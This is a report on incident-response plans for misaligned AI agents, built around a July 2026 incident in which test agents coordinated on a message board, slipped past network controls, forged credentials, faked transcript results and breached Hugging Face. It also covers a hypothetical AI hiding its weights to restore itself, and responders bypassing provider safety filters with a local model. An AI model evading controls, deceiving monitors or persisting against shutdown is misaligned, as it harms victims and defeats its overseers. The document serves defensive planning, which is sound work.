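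Security companies tend to agree. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* argues that security fundamentals still decide the outcome, and Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* describes the agents' techniques as largely familiar. Elastic, which claims its existing rules would detect such agents, and Ottenheimer, who criticizes OpenAI's early clean-up, take a similar view.

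Before the public knew about the message board, SANS Internet Storm Center offered some reassurance by citing benchmarks in which the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of exploitation tasks. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks at least once. That figure combines many attempts by several models, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier results, but it suggests that defenders have less time than the first accounts implied.

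Some security professionals also have doubts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a review by security executives, warns that basic security hygiene alone can't stop autonomous agents. Rob T. Lee, one of its authors, writes for the SANS Institute that most response playbooks are implicitly designed for an attacker who pauses between phases, tires of failure and leaves real evidence. The July agents didn't behave like this. Their scattered benchmark code looked so much like rootkits (malicious software that hides on a machine) that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

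Even so, the post-mortem proposes remedies that add to existing practice. It advises companies to treat every agent as a privileged insider with firm limits. Lee lists a named human owner for each agent, shutdown authority agreed in advance, and fake credentials and systems to expose intruders.

The argument for extending the security playbook is strong when agents attack an organisation from outside, as Hugging Face's recovery showed, but it is less complete for the agents' operator. OpenAI's remark about the rules of intrusions comes from a discussion of how organisations should defend themselves against groups of agents. OpenAI also had to decide what to do with a model it owned, which those rules don't cover.

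### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is a detailed attempt to write down the additions. The coalition, an industry group hosted by the standards body OASIS, based the framework on NIST's Revision 3 and published it in October 2025, nine months before the July incident.

**Preparation.** The coalition asks organisations to list their models, datasets, prompts and the software these depend on, and to decide who may deploy new weights. In its sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer carries out the shutdown. Teams practise with simulated incidents every quarter. Such a list would have helped OpenAI find the little-used checkpoint that it shut down only on 29 July. But in the framework's summary, the coalition asks for an inventory of *production*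 models, and an inventory limited to those would have omitted OpenAI's research prototype.

**Detection and logging.** Ordinary security logs record logins, network traffic and programs. The coalition adds the full prompt and output, the model's version, the documents it retrieved, every tool call, and an identifier that links one session's events across systems. Responders need the raw record because they may not be able to reproduce an output. Session identifiers could have helped OpenAI tell its agents apart when they all used one login. However, the coalition's list of essential log fields has no separate entry for a model's reasoning text, which was the most revealing evidence in July.

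**Triage.** Responders confirm that an incident has happened, classify it, and estimate which users and data it affects. The framework's detailed list has five groups:

- data incidents, such as someone tampering with training data
- model incidents, such as theft of the weights
- deployment incidents, such as hidden instructions in a prompt
- infrastructure incidents, such as unauthorised access to the servers
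- user interaction incidents, such as someone using a model to write malware

Responders then try to identify the attacker and work out whether the attack was targeted or opportunistic. For the July agents, they would have been looking for a human attacker when there was none.

**Containment.** Responders first copy the evidence, including the model's weights. The next steps depend on how the system is built. Responders might filter the inputs of a simple chatbot, reset the memory of one that remembers earlier conversations, or quarantine the documents that a model searches. For an agent, they disable tools and tighten permissions. Disabling tools is clearly better than isolating a host, but it fails if the agent can restore its own access, as the July agents did by forging credentials.

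For recovery, the coalition recommends removing poisoned data, restoring a secure version of the model or retraining it from a trusted starting point, and then trying to reproduce the attack. The service returns in stages, with leadership approval and closer monitoring. These steps work well if somebody tampered with a good model, but much less well if the developer's own training caused the fault.

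### Whether any playbook treats the model as the adversary

The framework includes six sample playbooks, step-by-step plans that software can partly carry out because they follow a standard format. They cover poisoned training data, malicious instructions in prompts, false memories planted in an agent, misleading labels on documents a model retrieves, stolen cloud credentials, and planted memories or documents that a trigger activates.

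All six playbooks respond to something an outsider has done, and none treats the model itself as the adversary. The closest is a step in the prompt playbook called "Disable Malicious GPT Agent", in which responders take an agent offline and send it for security review. In that step, the agent is malicious because somebody put bad instructions in its configuration. The playbook doesn't tell responders to stop other copies of the model or to check whether the model's training was at fault.

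The list of deployment incidents includes "Rogue Agentic AI", which the coalition defines as an agent taking unexpected actions. Its example is an agent that closes a curtain when a user says "thanks". This category has no playbook, and the example gives responders little idea of how serious such a case could become.

The coalition was mainly worried about outsiders manipulating AI systems. When it announced the framework, it pointed out that an attacker may no longer need to break in, because asking a chatbot the right questions may be enough (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025). That was a sensible priority in 2025, when this was already happening. But the danger of a model acting against its operators was also known, because Anthropic had published its tests of models as malicious insiders four months before the announcement.

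The playbook that best fits the July incident covers stolen cloud credentials and has the least to do with AI. Its steps are to isolate the affected machine, disable the keys, check what permissions they carried, look for stolen data and notify those affected. The framework pairs it with a case study of the 2019 breach at Capital One, in which a former employee of the bank's cloud provider took data on more than 106 million people. Hugging Face took many of the same steps in July, which supports the view that a victim of AI agents can mostly use an ordinary incident response plan.

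### Microsoft's guidance and the federal playbooks

Microsoft's guidance is shorter and deals mainly with AI products that generate harmful content. It keeps several old principles: one person is in command, containment comes before investigation, and nobody is punished for raising a false alarm, because escalating late can do far more harm than escalating unnecessarily. This last principle might have changed the 27 June decision by OpenAI's on-call staff to let the test continue.

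Microsoft also has a timetable for repairs:

1. Within the first hour, block inputs known to cause harm, add filters and restrict access.
2. Over the next 24 hours, look for related cases and widen the restrictions.
3. Then correct the filters or the model, which may take much longer.

Close monitoring follows each stage, because a model that passes one test may fail the next. An operator could use the same timetable for a misaligned agent, though not every step would help. In July, for example, there were no malicious inputs to block at the start, because OpenAI had written the test instructions itself, so restricting access would have been far more useful.

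Microsoft also raises the problem that many AI products keep few logs to protect users' privacy, which leaves investigators with little evidence. Operators need to settle this in advance because they can't recover records they never kept.

The US government's plans have developed more slowly. ITPro's *CISA unveils government cyber security response playbooks* describes two playbooks that CISA wrote for federal civilian agencies after a 2021 executive order by President Biden, one for incidents and one for software vulnerabilities. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which also proposed the AI-ISAC, called for revising them to account for AI systems and to require agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers. That requirement would help in a case like OpenAI's, where the security responders didn't understand what messages between agents meant.

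CISA has worked on AI incidents both before and after the plan. In January 2025, CISA (2025) released a voluntary playbook for sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. In May 2026, it released guidance on AI agents, written with international partners, according to Forkast. IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that a June executive order directed the agency to expand federal programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools and help critical infrastructure get access to them. That order treats AI as a tool for defenders. CISA may struggle to do this work because its resources are shrinking and its role has diminished, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

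The definition of an AI incident also matters. In an exercise for more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, CISA used a definition, quoted by SecurityWeek, that covers events that endanger an AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or the information stored on them. If an AI system breaks into another company but is itself unharmed, the event doesn't clearly qualify. NIST's general definition of a cybersecurity incident would cover that case, so a revised federal playbook could fix the problem by extending the AI definition to harm that an AI system does to others.

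### Putting the response inside the agent

Human responders may be too slow for an agent that acts every few seconds. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) therefore built detection, containment and recovery into the agent's own working loop. They call this the first incident response framework for agents based on language models.

A developer writes rules in plain language, each with three parts. The trigger specifies which tool activates the rule, the check describes what would count as an incident, and the remedy sets out how the agent should respond. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the agent checks after each run of Python code whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it deletes the copy, looks for other exposed files and abandons the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future, which the researchers count as eradication.

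The researchers tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5. One wrote code, one handled objects in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks from existing datasets and judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. The table shows the combined results.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Future repeats blocked |
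|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 judged reversible | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of those 35. Its checks made safe tasks take about 40% longer. Its remedies took about 10 to 26 seconds on average, much faster than calling a person.

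These are good results for known kinds of accident. But the researchers wrote the rules from the datasets' own descriptions of the risks, so the tests provide little evidence about misconduct that nobody has anticipated. The perfect score for remedies in the coding tests is also less impressive because Xiao and colleagues judged 18 of the 25 categories irreversible, and those categories produced 445 of the 567 incidents. If an agent posts sensitive files online, for example, it can block a repeat but can't undo the exposure.

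A bigger problem is that AIR relies on the agent to decide whether it has caused an incident, carry out the remedy and write the rule that will restrict it later, even when that agent is the suspect. In the tests, the danger came from the task, and the agent had no evident reason to hide what it had done. The July agents did have a reason, and some faked command results in their transcripts. An agent like that could report that nothing was wrong, or use the remedy as an excuse to delete evidence.

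Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning. They suggest that the agent report how confident it is, so that people or another system can review doubtful cases. This would help with an honest agent that is unsure, but a deceptive one could report high confidence.

The design would be safer if a separate system with its own access to the logs ran the checks, and if the agent couldn't alter the controls that stop it. The plain-language rules would still be useful because they can describe harm that a list of forbidden commands would miss. But the design would then be closer to an outside monitor than to an agent that responds to its own incidents, and it would have an outside monitor's weaknesses.

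### When the responders' own tools refuse

Hugging Face needed AI to investigate the July attack because the attackers' log was too long to work through quickly by hand. Its team first tried leading commercial models through their providers' online services. Reconstructing the attack required submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

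Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the company first tried an unnamed model from a leading US developer. The team then switched to GLM 5.2, the openly released Chinese model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, where the providers' filters didn't apply (also described in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

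The filters put the defender at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had switched off the equivalent filters for the agents under test while the victim's investigators had to work around theirs. Hugging Face reported its experience to the providers concerned but didn't conclude that providers should remove the filters. Providers could approve known security teams in advance, since a request that would be dangerous from a stranger may be routine from a responder. Until that works reliably, giving operators of critical infrastructure access to the best models, as the June order intends, won't guarantee that those models will help in an emergency.

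Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and test it, before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends trying any model in the response plan on real malicious material, because a model that summarises ordinary alerts well may still refuse the most important work. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials and evidence inside the organisation. The attack on Hugging Face turned out to come from an AI developer's own tests, so if Hugging Face had used that developer's service, it would have sent evidence to the company responsible. Smaller organisations may lack the computers to run a capable model and would then need to arrange access through someone they trust.

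### Investigating a model with the same model

A model that agrees to help with an investigation may still be the wrong one to use. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it by hand.

Besides Sol's tendency to judge the agents too charitably, the investigators worried that reading the transcripts could make it more likely to side with the agents it was supposed to investigate, since the transcripts were full of agents persuading each other to cooperate. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly warns that attackers may target AI tools used in forensic work, and suggests running such tools in isolated environments. Isolation would protect other systems from a compromised tool, but it wouldn't make the tool's conclusions reliable.

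Using a different model reduces the risk of shared faults, but responders may not know which model to avoid. When Hugging Face chose GLM 5.2, it hadn't identified the attacker's model, so the team couldn't rule out that they were using another copy of it.

Responders who use an AI model to investigate an incident can test it. They could mix transcripts containing known misconduct into the evidence and measure how much of that misconduct the model reports. They could also give the same evidence to models from two developers and have people read the passages where the answers differ. Neither check would rule out deception, particularly if both models missed the same things, but the results would help responders judge how far to trust the analysis.

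### Which assumptions the additions repair

The table compares these proposals with the five assumptions behind ordinary incident response.

| Assumption | Main additions | Repaired for the operator's own model? |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary is external | Treat agents as privileged insiders, and escalate unauthorised coordination | Partly. The coalition's playbooks still look for an outside attacker |
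| The victim wants to report | Sharing procedures and voluntary channels | No. They help a willing operator but don't persuade a reluctant one |
| Isolating hosts contains the threat | Disable tools, revoke credentials and take the model offline | Largely, if the operator controls every copy and the agent can't undo the restrictions |
| Known indicators reveal it | Log prompts, outputs and tool calls, and check what actions mean | Partly. New kinds of misconduct may escape the rules, and a suspect agent can't be its own judge |
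| There is a clean version to restore | Clean the data and memory, roll back the model and monitor it afterwards | Only if the fault lies outside the weights or a trusted earlier model exists |

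## Response plans written for loss of control

Some researchers who study loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably constrain, stop or correct an AI system, want a separate kind of response plan for it. They think adding steps to a security playbook won't be enough. An ordinary incident response plan assumes that responders will recognise an incident, have the authority to stop it and be able to keep it stopped. These assumptions become doubtful if the AI system hides what it is doing, runs in places its operator doesn't control, or resists removal.

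The Hugging Face incident is a useful test of most of these plans because researchers published them before July 2026 and couldn't have tailored them to it. However, the incident was far milder than the events most of the plans describe. It is also a much weaker test of OpenAI's protocol, which OpenAI wrote afterwards.

### Gaps in detection, escalation and containment

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues examined what governments and developers would need in such an emergency. On detection, they found no agreement about which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Developers rely mainly on tests before release and on their own monitoring, and outsiders check little of this. A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, and people can run or modify an openly released model without anyone monitoring it.

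They found that developers' safety frameworks took inconsistent approaches to escalation, with no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

They consider ordinary containment tools essential but possibly insufficient. These include firewalls, malware detection and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for suspicious activity). The July incident gives some support to both parts of that judgement. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet, but the agent then got there through the package repository, which it was allowed to use. Better network rules could have closed that route too, so this alone doesn't show that ordinary tools can't work. The more serious worry is that an AI system might gain control of the tools themselves, since an agent with administrator rights over a firewall can change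 its rules.

Somani and colleagues want developers to write clear escalation protocols, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They ask governments to agree on a definition of loss of control, track computing resources, and consider mandatory reporting. This advice is sensible but leaves others to set the thresholds.

A written framework may not be enough either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026 or earlier, already listed loss of control among its risks and had a section on responding to critical safety incidents. The on-call staff still let the test continue on 27 June. They need to know which events call for using the framework.

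### Three degrees of loss of control

Some definitions of loss of control could cover both an AI agent that buys something without permission and the extinction of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, tried to separate such cases. They wrote it for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and could estimate the economic cost of 12. From these they derived three degrees:

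- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, which people can contain fairly easily
- Bounded loss of control: great damage, which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost
- Strict loss of control: permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction

The line between the first two categories is about $1.4 billion in economic losses. A 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded and four are Strict. Even the least costly of the 12 would cost about $30 billion.

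No published estimate of the July damage is near $1.4 billion, so the incident counts as a Deviation. Stix and colleagues define that category but devote the rest of the playbook to the other two. They say that some Deviations may be early warnings of worse events. They don't say which ones or what response those should trigger, which is what a company in OpenAI's position in June most needed to know.

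Their method also makes incidents like July's hard to identify. They wanted to rate each scenario by its severity and by its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But they used the same cost estimate for both, so no scenario could rate low on severity and high on persistence. The July agents did limited damage, yet they were back on the internet two days after OpenAI had repaired the repository. Such persistence should worry a responder even when the damage is small. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and call for research on cases where severity and persistence differ.

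### Limiting what a model can reach

Stix and colleagues focus on a model's surroundings, which an operator can change today, because nobody agrees which abilities make a model dangerous. They begin with the deployment context, meaning the model's task and the setting where it is used. A model that transcribes old documents for an army presents less risk than one that helps the army choose targets. They count AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, alongside military operations and critical infrastructure.

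An operator then looks at the model's affordances (the technical means it has to affect the world) and permissions (the actions it is allowed to take with them). For example, a model might be able to open a social media site but lack permission to post there. For each affordance, the operator asks whether the task requires it and what else the model could do with it. The operator keeps permissions to a minimum and reviews these choices at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

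These are mostly ways to prevent an incident. Stix and colleagues also call for emergency plans that are easy to put into action, but they don't write one. They argue that such plans will be necessary because commercial and military competition will push operators to give models more access, and eventually a model will have enough access and ability for misalignment or an ordinary malfunction to cause a disaster. After that, they think most paths lead to loss of control.

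This conclusion depends on how quickly the risk of each deployment falls. If 1,000 deployments each carried an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. If each carried a one-in-a-million chance, it would be about 0.1%. Stix and colleagues are right that nobody can prove the risk is zero, but that doesn't make disaster likely. An emergency plan is justified even if disaster is unlikely, as long as the risk is too large to ignore.

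### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher offers the most detailed plan for the response itself. The plan keeps the standard security sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery, which Gruetzemacher matches to the four phases in NIST's 2012 guide. Response still means containing the threat and then removing it. The new material covers how far containment may have to go and who or what should start it.

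The plan covers cases in which regaining control is extremely costly. If regaining control is impossible, a response can't help, so Gruetzemacher recommends investing beforehand in safeguards that would make recovery possible, for example by fitting energy systems with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate.

Damaging losses of control are either accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, operators lose control because systems interact too fast or people have come to depend on them too much. The right response is a circuit-breaker, an automatic cut-off that is quick to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have automatic shutdown systems. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

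In an adversarial case, where an AI system deliberately undermines human control, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, in which people take increasingly severe steps, each requiring more senior approval. They keep every step in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift. Three classes set the scale of the response:

| Class | Scale | Accidental case | Adversarial case |
|---|---|---|---|
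| 0 | At most one facility | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems as a countermeasure |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, joint international action |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

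Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore reserve them for an imminent threat to humanity's control of its future, and generally wouldn't let an automatic breaker trigger them.

Distinguishing accidents from adversaries helps in designing controls, but responders may not be able to tell them apart in time. Gruetzemacher lists unexpected coordination among agents as a kind of accident, which fits the July message board, but the agents also got around the repair as an adversary would. An operator could let a breaker stop the agents at once, before anyone decides which kind of case it is, and then handle the reset as if the case were adversarial until investigators know more.

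### Neutralising the threat before lifting containment

Gruetzemacher's most useful rule for an operator is that responders must neutralise a threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they recreate the conditions in which the incident began. Systems should first restart in a limited "safe mode" for diagnosis, and return to normal only after responders have verified that the threat is gone.

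Gruetzemacher suggests that, for some accidents, neutralisation may be as simple as shutting down the mechanism AI systems use to coordinate. In July, however, agents had a new message board within three days of the rebuild that erased the old one.

Adversarial cases could be much worse. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical contained AI system that has hidden pieces of its weights on consumers' devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restores the system once the authorities relax. The leftover keys in OpenAI's repository had a similar effect on a much smaller scale, though there is no sign that agents left them to preserve themselves.

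### Measures on a global scale

If an AI system spread across the world's computers, no single operator could contain it. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND assessed three extreme responses, each with serious limitations and risks: damaging electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

Vermeer examines ways to stop a rogue AI system, including an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth. Vermeer considers the pulse's effect on the system highly uncertain, partly because some equipment is shielded and modern systems can be resilient. The pulse could also destroy infrastructure that people depend on and start a nuclear escalation. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer found that completely shutting down the internet would be particularly difficult. Vermeer also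 considers specialised tools, including a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down the rogue system and "digital vermin" that would compete with it for computing resources. A hunter might need as much freedom as the system it was chasing, which could leave responders with two systems to control. Vermeer is also unsure whether the vermin could compete effectively.

Some governments have begun planning for AI emergencies in less extreme ways. China groups AI security incidents with natural and other national disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

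Global measures would have been absurd in July, because the models ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. Vermeer's findings still matter to ordinary operators because they show how uncertain and destructive the remaining options may be once an operator loses control of the weights.

### Looking for failed controls instead of an enemy

Safety engineers offer a different approach that doesn't require deciding whether a model is an adversary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from industries where accidents can kill people. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an organisation and its technology as one system of controls. An accident happens when those controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can occur even if every part works as designed.

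The simplest control system has four parts. A controller, such as an on-call engineer, decides what should happen. An actuator, such as a shutdown tool, carries out the decision by acting on the controlled process, here the running agents. The controller monitors the process through sensors, such as logs and alerts. The controller also has a mental picture of the process, and a wrong picture can lead to a bad decision even when the sensors work.

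STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure for finding weaknesses in such a system. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draw the control system. Next they identify when it would be harmful to give a command, fail to give it, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon. Finally they work out how each of these errors could happen. Barrett and colleagues add prompts that connect each part of the system with particular features of AI.

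The method describes OpenAI's summer well when applied to the command "stop the test". On 27 June, staff didn't give the command. The tests stopped in early July but resumed too soon, on 7 July. On 19 July, the command came more than five hours after the first alert. The sensors worked on all three occasions, but feedback had failed in late May, when what one team saw didn't reach the leaders who later ran the response.

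*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a later study using the same method, lists about 30 types of control failure. Researchers used a language model to generate about 250 ways in which controls could fail, had them checked, and grouped them into these types. The first type, in which a controller observes a system accurately but has an idea of danger that doesn't cover the actual harm, matches the on-call staff's mistake on 27 June. The study appeared in June 2026, before the public knew about these events. However, a list of 30 general types will probably contain something that fits almost any accident.

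The approach has two important limits. Barrett and colleagues analyse only a simple system with a single controller, and they list systems with several AI agents among the cases they haven't fully addressed. They also don't try to solve misalignment. An operator can use their method to find out that nobody has clear authority to stop a test, but not to learn why agents keep trying to escape the test.

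### OpenAI's misalignment protocol

OpenAI drew up its protocol in response to an actual incident, and the protocol is much closer to something an operator could use during an incident at night. Its triggers will include boundary violations, unauthorised coordination and getting past another organisation's security controls. OpenAI will sort the triggers by severity, with a set response for each level, and both automated monitors and employees can start the process.

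The protocol will also specify in advance who makes the main decisions, because stopping a test and restarting it call for different people. Whoever stops the test has to be awake, and whoever restarts it should have time to investigate the cause of the problem.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor of agents' reasoning flags concerning activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alert before they must pause the activity, so an hour could pass before the pause. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board only 26 minutes after first extracting them. The protocol could still have limited the damage that followed, but preventing such a theft would require an earlier warning or the automatic shutdown that OpenAI says it is working towards.

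When OpenAI described the protocol in August, it was still developing the severity levels and hadn't published who would hold which authority. This makes the protocol hard for outsiders to judge, because the effectiveness of a rule for "the most severe" alerts depends on which alerts are put in that group.

### The July incident under each plan

The table shows when each proposal would have led to action if OpenAI had been following it. Some of these dates are optimistic, because they assume that somebody recognised what the evidence showed.

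| Proposal | Earliest action | What OpenAI would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | No set point, because developers choose the thresholds | Written and practised an escalation protocol beforehand |
| Stix and colleagues | Before the tests began | Limited the repository's internet connection and what agents could do with it |
| Gruetzemacher | 26 May, if a breaker watched for internet access | Cut the agents off, and kept them off until it had neutralised the threat |
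| Vermeer | Never | Nothing, since global measures would be out of proportion |
| Barrett and colleagues | Before the tests began | Decided who could stop a test, and what information that person needed |
| OpenAI's protocol | Late May, when staff saw the message board | Escalated the case and probably paused the runs involved |

The earliest opportunity to act also required the least effort. An engineer following Stix and colleagues' advice would have asked why a server for installing software needed to accept messages from agents or fetch arbitrary web pages for them. Removing the agents' permission to write might have prevented the notes in May. But permissions can fail if the software that enforces them has a flaw, so removing the server's own internet connection would have been a stronger measure.

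By late May, agents had shown staff two of the signs that OpenAI's protocol is meant to catch, coordinating without permission and reaching the internet. The same evidence would probably have rated only 1 or 2 out of 5 on the warning scale of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Pausing would have been harder then than in July, because the agents were taking part in training runs for new models. A protocol can make that decision easier, but staff would still have had to be willing to interrupt valuable research over some notes and web requests that had caused no known damage.

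The case for a pause was much stronger on 27 June. The on-call staff decided that day's alert didn't require them to stop the test, though they didn't dismiss it as false. Under the new pause rule, that judgement would no longer be enough, because a test can continue only if the alarm is proven false. But the alert came from a network tool, which the pause rule doesn't cover, though the wider protocol will include such security signals.

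Even then, stopping one test might not have been enough, because by 17 June agents had exchanged messages on a second copy of the repository. Whoever paused the test would also have had to find that copy, remove the agents' administrator accounts and check which training runs were affected. Otherwise the next group of agents could have continued where the last one stopped.

Gruetzemacher's rule about neutralisation would have made the greatest difference on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed testing. Responders could have applied it without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, by asking whether they had removed whatever made the agents seize the repository. They had fixed the flaw the agents used, but knew too little about the agents' conduct to answer yes. If OpenAI had kept the tests off until responders could answer yes, the agents wouldn't have got back online the next day. The older security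 guidance could also have led to that decision, but Gruetzemacher's rule is clearer that the cause may be the AI system itself.

OpenAI's protocol does well in this comparison partly because OpenAI wrote it with these events in mind. Its example triggers closely match what the July agents did. A fairer test would be an incident with different signs, such as a single agent that quietly gives false results and never accesses a forbidden system.

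### Plans for catastrophe and smaller incidents

Gruetzemacher's plan and most of Stix and colleagues' playbook do not, by their own definitions, cover incidents the size of July's. Gruetzemacher's plan covers only cases that threaten catastrophe. It describes a milder condition, "sub-LOC", in which oversight has weakened but people have a straightforward way to regain full control. The July incident fits that description fairly well, and the plan's Class 0 measures would have suited it even though it falls outside the plan's scope.

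It makes sense to concentrate on the worst cases because they matter most and security teams already deal with many smaller ones. Apollo Research warns in its own summary of the playbook that treating every failure as a loss of control could lead to overreaction to minor events and poor preparation for serious ones.

But most incidents may fall in the middle of the range. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that much thinking about AI's future has focused on extremes, such as human extinction or radical abundance. Jackson, who works at RAND, expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life as companies connect agents to already complicated systems. Individual losses could run from millions to billions of dollars, far short of a national catastrophe, but add up to a very large sum.

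Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and leave little time to correct an error. The July incident looks much like one of these accidents. A missing file, a shared login and a scoring rule that agents misunderstood were each minor problems, but together they contributed to an attack on another company.

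A harm threshold is also hard to use in practice, because responders have to act before they know the final damage. On 27 June the known damage was close to nothing. A plan that starts only when losses reach a billion dollars misses the easiest chances to stop the incident. It makes more sense to trigger the first response based on what the agents are doing, and to use the possible harm to decide how far the response should go. OpenAI's protocol seems to work this way, and Gruetzemacher's Class 0 could too, if operators added their own triggers.

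### Untested plans

Nobody has shown in public that any of these plans works in a real loss of control. The closest thing to a trial is the Robot Insurgency exercise that Smith and colleagues described. It tested how people reason about such a crisis, but participants didn't have to shut down a real network or find hidden copies of a model. Operators can test the smaller measures much more easily. For example, OpenAI could send its on-call staff a realistic false alert one night and time how long they take to pause a harmless run.

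The plans also depend on somebody noticing the problem. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and argues that the response should still work if both are poor. This is true of a breaker that trips on something simple, such as a lost or unexpected connection. It is less convincing for escalation, which requires people to verify the threat before they take the most drastic steps. Gruetzemacher also suggests that catastrophic cases may often be easier to detect than milder ones. Even if they are, containment could be far more difficult by the time they are detected.

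OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor flags it, because the monitoring runs separately from the agent's work. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. The guide tells developers to stop sending further actions, keep the records and have someone review any changes the agent already made. Operators need a check that runs before any action that nobody can reverse, such as publishing stolen data.

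The cost of a mistake depends on the measure taken. As a rough rule, stopping is worthwhile when it costs less than the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the threat is real and the chance that stopping will work. If pausing a test costs $10,000 and has a 50% chance of preventing a $10 million intrusion, the pause is worthwhile when there is more than a 0.2% chance that the threat is real. If shutting down a country's networks costs $20 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster, that chance has to be more than 40%.

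These figures are invented, but they show why an operator can reasonably stop a test on weak evidence, while a government needs much stronger evidence before it cuts off hospitals and banks. However, if staff stop many harmless runs, researchers may press them to raise the threshold, and the next real alert may then fall below it. An operator therefore needs to record how many pauses were unnecessary and make it quick to restart a safe run, without making it easier to restart a run whose alert nobody has explained.
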